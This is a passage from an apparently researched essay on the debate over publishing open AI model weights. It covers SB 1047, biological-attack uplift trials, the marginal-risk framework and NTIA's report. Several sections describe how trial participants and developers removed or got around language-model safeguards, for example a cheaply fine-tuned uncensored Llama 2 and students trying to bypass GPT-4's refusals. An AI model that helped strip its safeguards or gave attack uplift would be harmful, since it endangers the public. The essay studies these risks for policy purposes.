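Seger's report, written with co-authors at the Centre for the Governance of AI and elsewhere and published that same September, made the most developed argument for restriction. Seger and her co-authors agreed that open source had been good for software and for most AI so far, and that current models had arguably not crossed the threshold for the most extreme risks, such as helping people build biological weapons. But they thought it prudent to assume that the next generation might, and concluded that developers should not publish the weights of some future models, "at least initially".

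Seger's team, drawing on earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, argued mainly that flaws would be harder to deal with in AI than in ordinary software. In ordinary software, attackers would often find a flaw anyway, a fix is usually quick and complete, and automatic updates deliver it to most users. The team expected all three to be less true of AI. Researchers understand little of what happens inside a model, so fixes take longer and often fail to remove the problem. People who have downloaded the weights may also have a reason to refuse a corrected version. A software update normally protects the user, but a safety update to an image generator might stop them from making nude pictures.

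These are claims about how the world works, and the paper called its conclusion tentative. It also discussed less risky ways to get the benefits of openness, such as sending weights only to vetted researchers, paying the public to report flaws, and letting citizens help decide what companies release. None of these fully replaces open weights, and the paper acknowledged that a developer that chooses its own auditors may choose friendly ones. The position was clearly not anchored, since the paper predicted that some models would become safe to publish as society's defences improved. But it was hard to test because, as the paper admitted, nobody could easily tell when a model had crossed the critical line.

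Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio lent credibility to the fear of catastrophe. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with LeCun for work on the methods behind modern AI. Hinton has compared publishing the weights of the largest models to letting people buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an American electronics chain. Bengio, a long-time supporter of open-source research, told Blumenthal's subcommittee in July 2023 that publishing the small minority of dangerous systems would make them available to bad actors.

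Hinton's comparison contains two factual claims. One is that the weights are the hard part to obtain, as uranium or plutonium is for a bomb, and the cost of training supports this. The other, that the weights will be comparably destructive, was a forecast, and the analogy leaves out that a model, unlike a bomb, can also help the defenders. LeCun thought language models were much further from human intelligence than his two colleagues did. All three presumably wanted to avoid a catastrophe, so evidence could in principle have settled much of their dispute.

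Brooks divides the debate into three camps: those who would rather nobody developed these models, those who want to develop and publish them, and those who want to develop them but keep the weights private. He thinks the first two positions each make sense within their own values, and he is most critical of the third. Elmore, who also campaigned for a pause in AI development, belonged mostly to the first camp and Seger's team to the third. Elmore and the team agreed about Meta, but a well-guarded closed model would have removed much of the team's concern and little of Elmore's.

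### The fight over SB 1047

The two coalitions clashed over a California bill in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to give the state attorney general a safety plan and be able to shut down models under their control, and they could have been liable for catastrophic harm. The state Senate passed the bill 32–1 in May, but by July Fortune (2024) was describing a bitter fight between AI safety experts and some of the biggest venture investors.

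a16z said the bill would destroy open-source AI, because nobody can shut down a model that other people have downloaded. Garrison Lovely, in *Lies and deception*, showed that this was wrong: Wiener had amended the bill to make it explicit that the duty did not extend to copies outside the developer's control. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress, had a stronger objection. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats, she predicted that developers would stop releasing open models if the law made them liable for other people's misuse. The final bill asked developers to take reasonable care over modified versions too, and it is hard to see how Meta could have done so after publishing the weights. Nobody knows whether her prediction was right, since the bill never became law.

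Mozilla (2024) published a more conciliatory letter with EleutherAI and Hugging Face. They supported the bill's goals and praised its plan for a public computing centre, but thought its burdens on open developers were unreasonable. They wrote that the maker of a word processor cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. The comparison is persuasive only if a powerful model gives criminals about as much help as a word processor does, which is a claim about uplift, and it would fail for a model that could guide a novice through making a virus.

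Midha, speaking for a16z, called the bill a "regressive tax" on innovation and wanted lawmakers to regulate risky applications and malicious users instead of models. In its letter to Wiener, *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a16z added that the bill would weaken America's lead in technology. Wiener might have won over Mozilla by rewriting the parts that affected open models, but a16z would still have objected to regulating models at all.

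Both sides said they were standing up to big technology companies. Midha called the bill "blatant regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would bend the rules to suit themselves. Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, responded to the veto with *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), whose full headline also demanded "Accountability of Big Tech". OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill or raised serious objections to it, which is some evidence that it didn't serve their interests, although Anthropic cautiously favoured the amended version. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill.

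Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he noted with pride that the state is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. In Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action's *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's sponsors cited the same figure to show how much the world had lost. Newsom's main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could therefore give the public a "false sense of security", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Open-source advocates celebrated the veto. But if smaller models can be just as dangerous, the natural remedy is a law that also covers them, including the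 open-weight models that start-ups and universities were using.

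## 2023–2026: Experiments on whether language models help people plan biological attacks

Mozilla's comparison between AI models and word processors depends on how much a model helps criminals. Since 2023, researchers have run experiments with human participants to measure how much models help people plan biological attacks.

### How an uplift study works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they worry about, often novices or students, and randomly assign them to two groups. The control group may use only the internet, while the other group may also use a language model. Both groups do the same task, such as answering questions about viruses, writing a plan or working in a laboratory, and experts score the results without knowing who had the model. Random assignment matters because the more able people might otherwise end up with the model. Researchers also need the control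 group to tell whether the model helped, since a lot of dangerous information is already online.

Some difference between the groups will appear by chance even if the model is useless. Researchers therefore calculate a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one they found if the model had no effect. By convention, they call a result statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05 and null otherwise.

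A null result means only that chance could explain the difference between the groups, though people often read it as proof that there was no effect. The confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, is more informative. An interval from 0.9 to 1.1 times the control group's success rate excludes any large uplift, while one from 0.2 to 5 times excludes very little. Even a precise null result applies only to the models, people and task in that trial.

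### The first studies, 2023 and January 2024

The earliest of these experiments was about open weights. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) described an event at MIT with 17 participants, from novices to graduate students in biology. They played bioterrorists seeking to obtain the 1918 influenza virus, which the researchers chose because most people now have some immunity to it. The participants typed openly malicious requests into two versions of Llama 2. Meta's version almost always refused, while a version that other developers had fine-tuned to remove its safeguards nearly always tried to help.

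No participant gathered all the information they needed within one to three hours, although one came very close. All but one participant found the uncensored version, which had cost about $200 to create, much more helpful. Gopal's team concluded that publishing the weights of more capable future models would help people acquire pandemic agents, however good the original safeguards were, and proposed making developers liable for catastrophic misuse.

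The experiment did not measure uplift because no group used the internet alone. Gopal's team acknowledged that a skilled person could work out several routes to the virus from public sources, so the participants might have done as well with a search engine. When OpenAI reviewed this and similar work a few months later, it said it was still unclear whether models improved on existing resources. The experiment was, however, good evidence that people can strip the safeguards from open weights cheaply.

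RAND, an American research organisation, did include a control group. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reported on 12 teams of three people. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to plan an attack in one of four imaginary scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a language model from the summer of 2023. Experts scored each plan from 1 to 9 for biological feasibility and for operational feasibility. The researchers multiplied the scores and took the square root, so a plan that scored 9 and 1 would get 3 rather than the average of 5.

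Teams with a model averaged 3.30, which was 0.22 points lower than the 3.52 averaged by teams with only the internet (p = 0.64). The published figures imply a confidence interval of roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points for the difference, so the results make a big improvement unlikely but do not exclude a modest one. The exercise had only four control teams, whose scores ranged from 2.99 to 4.32. The best plan scored 5.24 and came from an extra team that was skilled at getting round safeguards, but its members did well mainly because they read the academic literature carefully.

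One of RAND's two models refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to Google. The null result may therefore partly reflect the model's safeguards, which a person with open weights could have removed. Mouton's team also said it had not measured how far the models were from being useful. Walsh (2024) thought RAND had still overstated its result by concluding that language models did not increase the risk of an attack, when it had tested only planning.

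OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported a larger trial the same month. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, and gave half of each group access to GPT-4. Everyone answered five questions covering the stages of creating a biological threat. On a 10-point scale, GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. It raised completeness by 0.82 and 0.41 points, though this may only mean that people with the model wrote longer answers.

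None of these gains was statistically significant under the standard OpenAI applied, which was stricter than usual because it had 50 comparisons to make, across five measures, five questions and two groups. At the usual standard, two or three of those would look significant by chance. OpenAI mentioned in a footnote that if it had tested only overall accuracy, the difference would have been significant. It also questioned whether the usual statistical practices suit this kind of research, since they are designed mainly to avoid false alarms, and missing a real danger may do far more harm than a false alarm.

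The experts used a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to bypass its safeguards. The experts' larger gain may therefore be due as much to the lack of refusals as to their training.

### Better scores on paper, 2025 and 2026

By early 2025, models were answering difficult biology questions better than most specialists. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test of practical virology troubleshooting, using questions in the experts' own specialities. But the test did not measure what a novice could do with the model's help.

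Anthropic ran its own uplift trials that year, which tested planning. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists the results as uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. The trials contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. But developers' trials of this kind have sometimes had only eight to ten participants, so one or two unusually able people can change the ratio a lot.

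A larger study confirmed that models help novices solve biology problems on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of these problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to several leading models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

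The study was not fully randomised, because ten participants, who had no scientific background, alternated between working with and without models in a fixed order. The effect was probably too large for this to explain it. Surprisingly, the models often did better alone than when a novice was using them, which suggests that the novices did not know what to ask or which answers to trust.

In Amazon's trial, published in July 2026, Gupta's team was more cautious about what counts as uplift. The trial covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Most participants had taken at least one relevant college course but had not completed a degree in the subject. Some planned with a model from the start, some planned without one, and others wrote a plan unaided and then revised it with a model, so the researchers could distinguish help with creating a plan from help with improving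 one.

Participants in Amazon's study sometimes produced plans with expert-level instructions, but the researchers confirmed a material uplift only for radiological attacks. In biology, the model's help did not meet their standard for a confirmed improvement over public tools. An evaluator who looked only at the quality of the instructions might have judged the risk to be greater.

### The laboratory trial

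A biological attack takes practical work as well as a plan. To find out whether models help with that work, the non-profit Active Site ran a randomised trial in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the results the following February. Earlier public trials of hands-on work had involved ten people or fewer. This one had 153 participants with little or no laboratory experience, who spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. Of the participants, 76 could use only the internet, while 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

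Four people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%; p = 0.759). The ratio of the success rates was 0.79 (confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, but even this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059).

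Hong's team also tracked progress through 22 steps of the work, and at 21 of them a larger share of the group with models had got that far. They pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that a model would multiply a novice's chance of success on a typical task by 1.42. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so a model could have hindered novices slightly or helped them substantially. Over the eight weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, and both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource.

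*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Hong's team reports their forecast that 12% of people without models and 27% of people with them would complete the core tasks. The forecasters overestimated both how well novices would do and how much the models would help them.

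Models that did very well on tests helped little in the laboratory. A popular explanation is that novices lack tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire by doing something rather than reading about it. If this lack is the main obstacle, better models may not help much, because a novice would still be clumsy.

But in November 2026 researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, published evidence that bad advice was also to blame. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They looked at the task with the most planning, in which participants had to choose materials and a method before starting the practical work. They found from the notebooks that only 29 people with models had used the right materials and method, whereas the original analysis implied that 56 had chosen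 correctly. Twelve of the 29 finished the task, a success rate of 41%. The original count gave a rate of 21%, which made practical skill look like the main problem.

This does not prove that the other participants would have succeeded with better advice, since those who chose well may also have been better at the work itself. But Rodriguez's team found that 2026 models no longer made several of the important mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might well find more uplift. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak also warn against relying on attackers' inexperience for protection, because they think the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

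### What a small trial can miss

The confidence interval in Hong's trial had an upper bound of 2.62. Ruth and Chen, the imaginary pair who would both accept a release if it gave attackers less than a sixfold uplift, could therefore agree that the models of mid-2025 were under their limit. But they would have to assume that the trial resembled a real attack, and it was much easier. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous project.

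The harder a task is, the less a trial of this size can reveal about it. Suppose that 1 novice in 1,000 could carry out a real attack unaided, and that a model raises this to 1 in 100. That is a tenfold uplift, well above Ruth and Chen's limit. If 77 such novices have the model, each has a 99% chance of failing, and the chance that all of them fail is

0.99⁷⁷ ≈ 0.46

So nearly half the time, the trial would record no successes among people with the model. If the control group also had none, the group with the model would need at least five successes for a statistically significant result. Even with a tenfold uplift, that would happen in only about one trial in a thousand.

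Success does not have to be that rare for this to be a problem. A standard formula gives the number of people each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting a change in the success rate from p₁ to p₂:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

To reliably detect a model doubling the success rate from 5% to 10%, a trial needs about 430 people per group, more than five times as many as in the largest laboratory trial so far. Hong's team had expected success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, for which about 75 people per group would have been enough. At the low rates the team observed, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

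Bigger trials would help, but one of the trial's organisers wrote in GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* that the main obstacle to running them was a shortage of skilled people, especially in operations, rather than cost. The article recommends running new trials every six months because rigorous long studies don't fit developers' release schedules. It adds that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effects. For example, participants may try less hard than a committed terrorist, but they also work in a well-equipped laboratory and don't have to hide from the police.

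A null result therefore does not settle what to do. Someone who thinks the advocates of restriction must prove their case can reasonably say that Hong's trial did not prove it, while someone who thinks developers must show that a release is safe may still be worried by the upper end of the confidence interval.

### From closed models to open ones

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), a paper about open-weight releases, treats human uplift trials as a direct way to measure what a model adds. But apart from Gopal's experiment, the biology trials described so far mostly or entirely tested closed models. How well their results apply to open-weight models depends first on whether safeguards were active during the trial. RAND's result is a poor guide because refusals hindered its teams. The results for OpenAI's experts are more relevant because their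 version of GPT-4 did not refuse. Hong's results are also more relevant because the developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous exchanges, were off.

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards on closed models, so those safeguards may have made little difference. If so, open weights gave novices less of an advantage in 2025 than the theory suggests. But none of these trials measured how well stronger safeguards and account bans on closed models would deter an attacker.

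When open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones, a trial of the best closed models also suggests what open-weight models will soon be able to do. By late 2026, the best open-weight models had probably overtaken the closed models in Hong's trial, so its null result may be out of date for both kinds. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also fine-tune it on specialist material. Gopal's team tried this with virology papers for about $20 and saw no appreciable improvement, but that was a cheap attempt on a weak model. OpenAI made a more serious attempt, using worst-case fine-tuning, before it released gpt-oss in August 2025.

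A trial's result also depends on its control group. Most of these trials compared a model with the internet, which was sensible when no capable model was available to download. In November 2026, the American company Reflection AI released Beam, its first open-weight model. Its small trial of Beam with novices used Kimi K3, an existing Chinese open-weight model, as the baseline. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the result was not statistically significant. This is some evidence that Beam adds little for a person who already has Kimi K3, but it does not show how much either model adds to the internet.

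Small trials are especially risky with this kind of baseline. Suppose ten developers in a row each release a model that is 20% more helpful to an attacker than the one before, and each developer runs a trial too small to detect that difference. All ten would report a null result, but the last model would be about six times (1.2¹⁰) as helpful as the model that preceded all ten.

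## 2023–2024: The marginal-risk framework and its adoption by the US government

In December 2023, a month before RAND and OpenAI published their biology trials, *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor et al., 2023) advised governments to focus on marginal risk, the risk that open models add beyond that of closed models or older technology such as search engines. The researchers, mostly at Stanford and Princeton, did not dispute that criminals could misuse open models, but they found little rigorous evidence for most of the harms people feared.

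They argued that, for several of these harms, open models supply something that was already easy to get. Propagandists find it harder to spread disinformation than to write it. The danger of a phishing email usually comes from the malicious software that accompanies the text, which email services and operating systems already try to block. It was also unclear whether scams using cloned voices worked better than traditional ones. The clearest exception was sexual imagery. Open image generators had made it much easier to produce fake nude pictures of real people and images of child sexual abuse, and closed models' safeguards worked relatively well against both.

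In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues turned the question of marginal risk into a six-step framework. The paper's 25 authors included employees of Meta, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and GitHub, as well as Stefano Maffulli of the Open Source Initiative. Several authors therefore had an interest in the answer, although a critic of open models could apply the same steps.

### The six steps, applied to fake sexual images

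The framework is adapted from threat modelling, which computer security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how. Kapoor's team demonstrated the framework on sexual images made by digitally altering pictures of people without their consent.

An analyst first identifies the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, because a lone hacker and a government would use different methods. In this case, the culprits are mostly individuals, or groups on platforms such as Reddit and Telegram, who make images of people they know or of public figures.

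The analyst then describes the existing risk, meaning the harm that would occur without open models. People had long used Photoshop to make such pictures, and face-swapping programs had made it easier. By 2020, a single Telegram bot using these cruder methods had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.

The framework's next step is to examine existing defences. The software ran on ordinary computers, so there was little hope of stopping people from making the images, but platforms could remove the ones people shared. The non-profit Stop NCII coordinated these removals.

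The analyst looks for evidence of marginal risk only after this groundwork. Kapoor's team judged the marginal risk here to be considerable. A user can fine-tune an open image generator to make sexual images of a particular person, and once someone shares the fine-tuned version, people with no expertise can use it. Developers of closed image generators can block such requests, but users of open ones can easily get around the safeguards. Victims of such images included teenage girls in a Spanish town in 2023.

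The framework also covers how easy it is to defend against the new risk, since defences can improve in response. Keeping the image generators out of circulation was no longer feasible because many could run on an iPhone or a MacBook. But Kapoor's team thought it was feasible and justified to crack down on versions tailored to make sexual images and on the distribution of those images. Lawmakers had also proposed penalties, though anonymous and encrypted channels might make them ineffective.

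Finally, the analyst states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor's team assumed that people would keep misusing models already in circulation even if future ones had robust safeguards, and that some misuse would happen on small platforms or the dark web, where large platforms' moderators could not reach it.

The analysis therefore found a large marginal risk from open image generators as a group, but it does not follow that developers should stop releasing them. If people already have a capable generator on their laptops, releasing another of the same quality adds little risk, and rules for the sites that host the images may do more good than a ban on new models.

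The paper's other worked example, automated searches for security flaws in software, had the opposite result. Attackers already had free tools for this, and Kapoor's team knew of no evidence that any attacker had successfully used an open model for it. Closed models were not obviously safer. When the team gave ChatGPT and Llama 2 the same code containing a recently reported flaw, both found it. A programmer trying to fix the flaw might ask the same question, so the developer of a closed model would struggle to tell attackers from defenders. Defenders could also use the technology, as Google had done to extend a tool that finds bugs automatically.

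Kapoor's team concluded that the marginal risk was low at the time. They assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that more capable models would not greatly change the offence-defence balance. These assumptions are forecasts, so the conclusion could stop being true even if it was right in 2024.

### What earlier studies had left out

Kapoor's team also used the framework to assess earlier research. They chose one study for each of seven kinds of misuse and judged whether it had covered each step.

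| Misuse | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defences | Marginal risk | Ease of defence | Uncertainties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| Malicious software | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Disinformation | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Biological weapons | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Voice-cloning scams | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
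| Non-consensual sexual images | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Child sexual abuse images | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Four of the seven studies presented no evidence of marginal risk. The disinformation study showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but it left out the cost of running fake accounts and avoiding moderators, which is probably much larger. Seger's team discussed malicious software without comparing open models with information on the internet or with closed models whose safeguards an attacker had bypassed. Gopal's biology paper also made no comparison with the internet and did not account for existing controls on the purchase of raw materials.

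The study of non-consensual sexual images found that websites offering to make them received tens of millions of visitors and that open models had driven the sites' growth. It did not compare open models with closed ones or with Photoshop.

Only the study of child sexual abuse images, by Thiel and colleagues, covered every part of the framework. They found that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums they examined, so the existing problem with such images was small. Most of the computer-generated material came from versions of Stable Diffusion, and people had disabled the watermarks that might have identified it. Thiel and colleagues also explained that offenders could make new images of children who had already been abused, or claim that genuine images were fake, and that the police would have to search through more fakes to find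 real victims.

Nobody had shown that the marginal risk of open models was high for phishing or biological weapons, but the table does not show that it was low. Kapoor's team did not require the studies it scored to have compared open models with anything, so some fell short of a standard they were not designed to meet. The team said that an incomplete analysis was not necessarily flawed.

### Benefits that also lacked evidence

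According to the paper, companies can adapt open models to confidential data without sending that data to anyone, and developers have improved open models for languages such as Thai. But open developers usually lack the user feedback that helps closed developers improve their models.

Open weights let scientists repeat an experiment on exactly the same model, whereas closed developers regularly retire old ones. Scientists can also study behaviour that a closed model's filters would block, such as simulated abuse on social media. Other research requires more than the weights. To find out how a model acquires a bias, for example, researchers need its training data, which developers of open models do not usually publish.

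Open developers also tended to be more transparent, scoring an average of 20 percentage points higher than closed developers on a 2023 index, Bommasani and colleagues reported. But publishing weights does not by itself reveal where the data came from, how the developer treated its workers or how the model has affected people.

Kapoor's team hoped that open models would also make society less dependent on a single model whose flaws could cause many products to fail at once. They admitted that the economic benefits were largely undocumented and urged competition regulators to measure the effects of openness. Openness may do little for competition if customers choose models mainly for their quality. The benefits had therefore not met a standard of evidence as demanding as the one the paper set for risks.

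The paper did not present the framework as a complete method for deciding whether to release a model. The framework provides no way to weigh benefits against risks or account for unforeseen dangers, and the paper left out scenarios in which an AI system seizes power.

### The US government's report

President Biden had already asked for advice on open models in his executive order of 30 October 2023, which required a public consultation and a report from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department. The order was about "dual-use foundation models", which have at least tens of billions of parameters and could pose a serious danger, for example by helping non-experts make weapons.

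The consultation began in February 2024 with NTIA's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). The agency asked how the risks of open models compared with those of closed models and other sources of information, how long open models took to catch up with closed ones, and whether anyone could regain control of weights after their release. It received 332 comments.

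NTIA's final report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024), quoted the definition of marginal risk from Kapoor's paper. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater for open models than for closed ones, greater than for older technology or smaller AI models, and greater for future open models than for those already public. The last condition is reasonable for a government deciding what to restrict, but it raises the baseline with every release. NTIA seems to have seen this danger, because it added that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

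NTIA stated that no current model, open or closed, offered more help with biological or other weapons of mass destruction than the internet did. This claim was stronger than the RAND and OpenAI trials could support, since neither had ruled out a modest effect. NTIA thought the marginal risk of cyberattacks was unclear and expected phishing and similar deception to be the most significant near-term problem. It found experts divided on disinformation.

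NTIA's firmest finding was that open models had increased the risk of both child sexual abuse images and non-consensual sexual images of adults, compared with closed models and earlier technology. Realistic fakes had once required skill and a lot of time, but now people could produce enough of them to overwhelm moderators and the police. But NTIA also noted that someone had used a closed model to make the fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024.

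This finding did little to support restricting large models. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator that people used to make child abuse images, had only 860 million parameters, far below the size that Biden's order covered. The best-documented harm came from models that such a rule would miss, an objection Bommasani's team had already made to proposals to license models that take a lot of computing power to train.

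NTIA considered three policies: restricting the release of weights, monitoring the risks, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring and recommended no immediate restrictions. It concluded that the evidence did not show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be, and that a ban would make it harder to gather more evidence. It added that an American ban would not stop other countries from releasing models. The agency announced this finding under the headline *NTIA Supports Open Models to Promote AI Innovation*, and NTIA (2024) described its recommendations as "embracing openness", which sounds more settled than the report itself.

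### What would have changed NTIA's advice

NTIA wrote that the government should consider intervening if the marginal risks came to substantially outweigh the marginal benefits, and that restricting weights should require significant evidence. It wanted officials to keep a list of possible dangers, choose measurable warning signs for each, set thresholds, and decide in advance how they might respond when a model crossed one.

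An appendix illustrated the idea with a grid for weapons. One axis showed how much training a person would need to make a weapon with a model's help, from none to a doctorate, and the other showed how hard the materials were to obtain. If an average person could make the weapon even if the materials were heavily regulated, the government should consider restricting the models. If someone with a master's degree could make it using unrestricted materials from a specialist supplier, the government should consider restricting either the models or the materials. If it took a doctorate and heavily regulated materials, the government would not need to act. Uplift trials could help officials place a model on this grid. NTIA offered the grid as an example of how to decide, not as a set of real thresholds, so the report did not commit the government to act on any particular result.

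Another problem was that proof of a model's danger might arrive only after its release. NTIA therefore proposed watching the best closed models, since open ones would probably gain the same abilities later. It called this delay the "policymaking runway". If a closed model became dangerous in January and open models were eight months behind, the government would have until about September to decide what to do.

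### How much of the monitoring the government built

NTIA admitted in 2024 that the government could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively. Donald Trump revoked the order behind NTIA's report six months later, on his first day in office in January 2025, and signed a replacement three days after that, as Covington's *The White House Sets Forth Vision for AI Procurement and Deployment* (2025) recounts. The new order (Federal Register, 2025) required officials to review everything agencies had done under the old one.

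The US AI Safety Institute, which NTIA had expected to test leading models, survived. The advocacy group ARI noted that it was not a direct product of Biden's order. In June 2025 the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its mission towards national security and competitiveness, according to the AI Governance Handbook's *US Federal*. The White House's AI Action Plan, published the next month, encouraged both open-weight models and better ways to evaluate AI, according to the law firm Paul Hastings' summary, *White House Releases AI Action Plan*.

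CAISI later measured something very close to NTIA's runway. CAISI (2025) found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, still trailed the leading American models. CAISI (2026) put another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the frontier. In July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 before its weights were public. Moonshot had launched the model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by the 27th. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker at hacking than the newest leading models.

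The government therefore built a good part of the measurement that NTIA had asked for, but it does not appear to have published the thresholds and planned responses meant to accompany it. Officials can use an estimate of the capability lag to judge roughly how long they have to decide, but not what finding should make them act. For Kimi K3, their options were also limited because a Chinese company controlled whether the weights were published.

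## The value judgments inside the marginal-risk framework

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus, as of January 2025, that people should judge the release of weights by its marginal risk. But the same model can look safe or dangerous depending on the baseline, and no experiment can determine which baseline is right. An analyst also has to choose which harms to count, what period to count them over, and what to conclude when the evidence is unclear.

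### Compared with what?

Suppose criminals who use the best open-weight model cause 100 deaths a year. Developers then release ten better models, one after another, and each raises the yearly deaths by 5% compared with the model before. If the rule is that a release may add no more than 10%, all ten pass. But by the end, the number of deaths a year is

100 × 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 163

which is 63% higher than at the start. Every developer measured its model's effect correctly and obeyed the rule. If the rule had compared each release with the original model, the second release would already have failed, because two increases of 5% make 10.25%.

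The table shows how many deaths the tenth model adds under different baselines. The figures for the web and for closed models are also invented.

| Baseline | Deaths a year in that world | Deaths added |
|---|---|---|
| The web, with no AI models | 80 | 83 |
| Closed models with safeguards, and no open ones | 90 | 73 |
| The open model that preceded all ten | 100 | 63 |
| A law that stopped releases after the fifth | 128 | 35 |
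| The ninth release | 155 | 8 |

The developer of the tenth model could reasonably use the ninth as its baseline, because withholding the tenth would prevent only eight deaths a year. A lawmaker who could have stopped the series after the fifth release should care about the 35 deaths a year. Evidence can improve every number in the table, but choosing which row to use is a value judgment.

Even the developer's figure depends on a forecast of whether a rival would publish something similar anyway. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if companies account for the models they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to. The paper also recommends stating increases in absolute terms, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks. In the example above, the first release adds five deaths and the tenth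 adds nearly eight, although each is a 5% increase.

A fixed baseline would keep total risk from rising unnoticed, but it becomes harder to use over time. Ordinary search engines now include AI, so it is difficult even to recruit a control group that works as people did in 2022.

A rule with a moving baseline can also be strict. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that European transport regulation uses the principle that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. All ten models in the example would fail that test. The total rises because the baseline moves and the rule also tolerates small increases, and how much to tolerate is a value judgment.

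### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is inconclusive, the conclusion depends on which side has to prove its case. In February 2026 David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canada's House of Commons that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, which quotes him, gives an example from the same month. After extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

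When nobody can prove that a model is safe, requiring developers to do so would prevent anyone from publishing its weights, but if critics had to prove danger instead, their proof might not come until after the weights had spread.

The choice between these rules is largely a choice about which mistake is worse. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. Let D be the net harm from releasing a dangerous model and B the benefit people lose if the developer withholds a harmless one. Releasing the model is better on average only if

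0.1 × D < 0.9 × B

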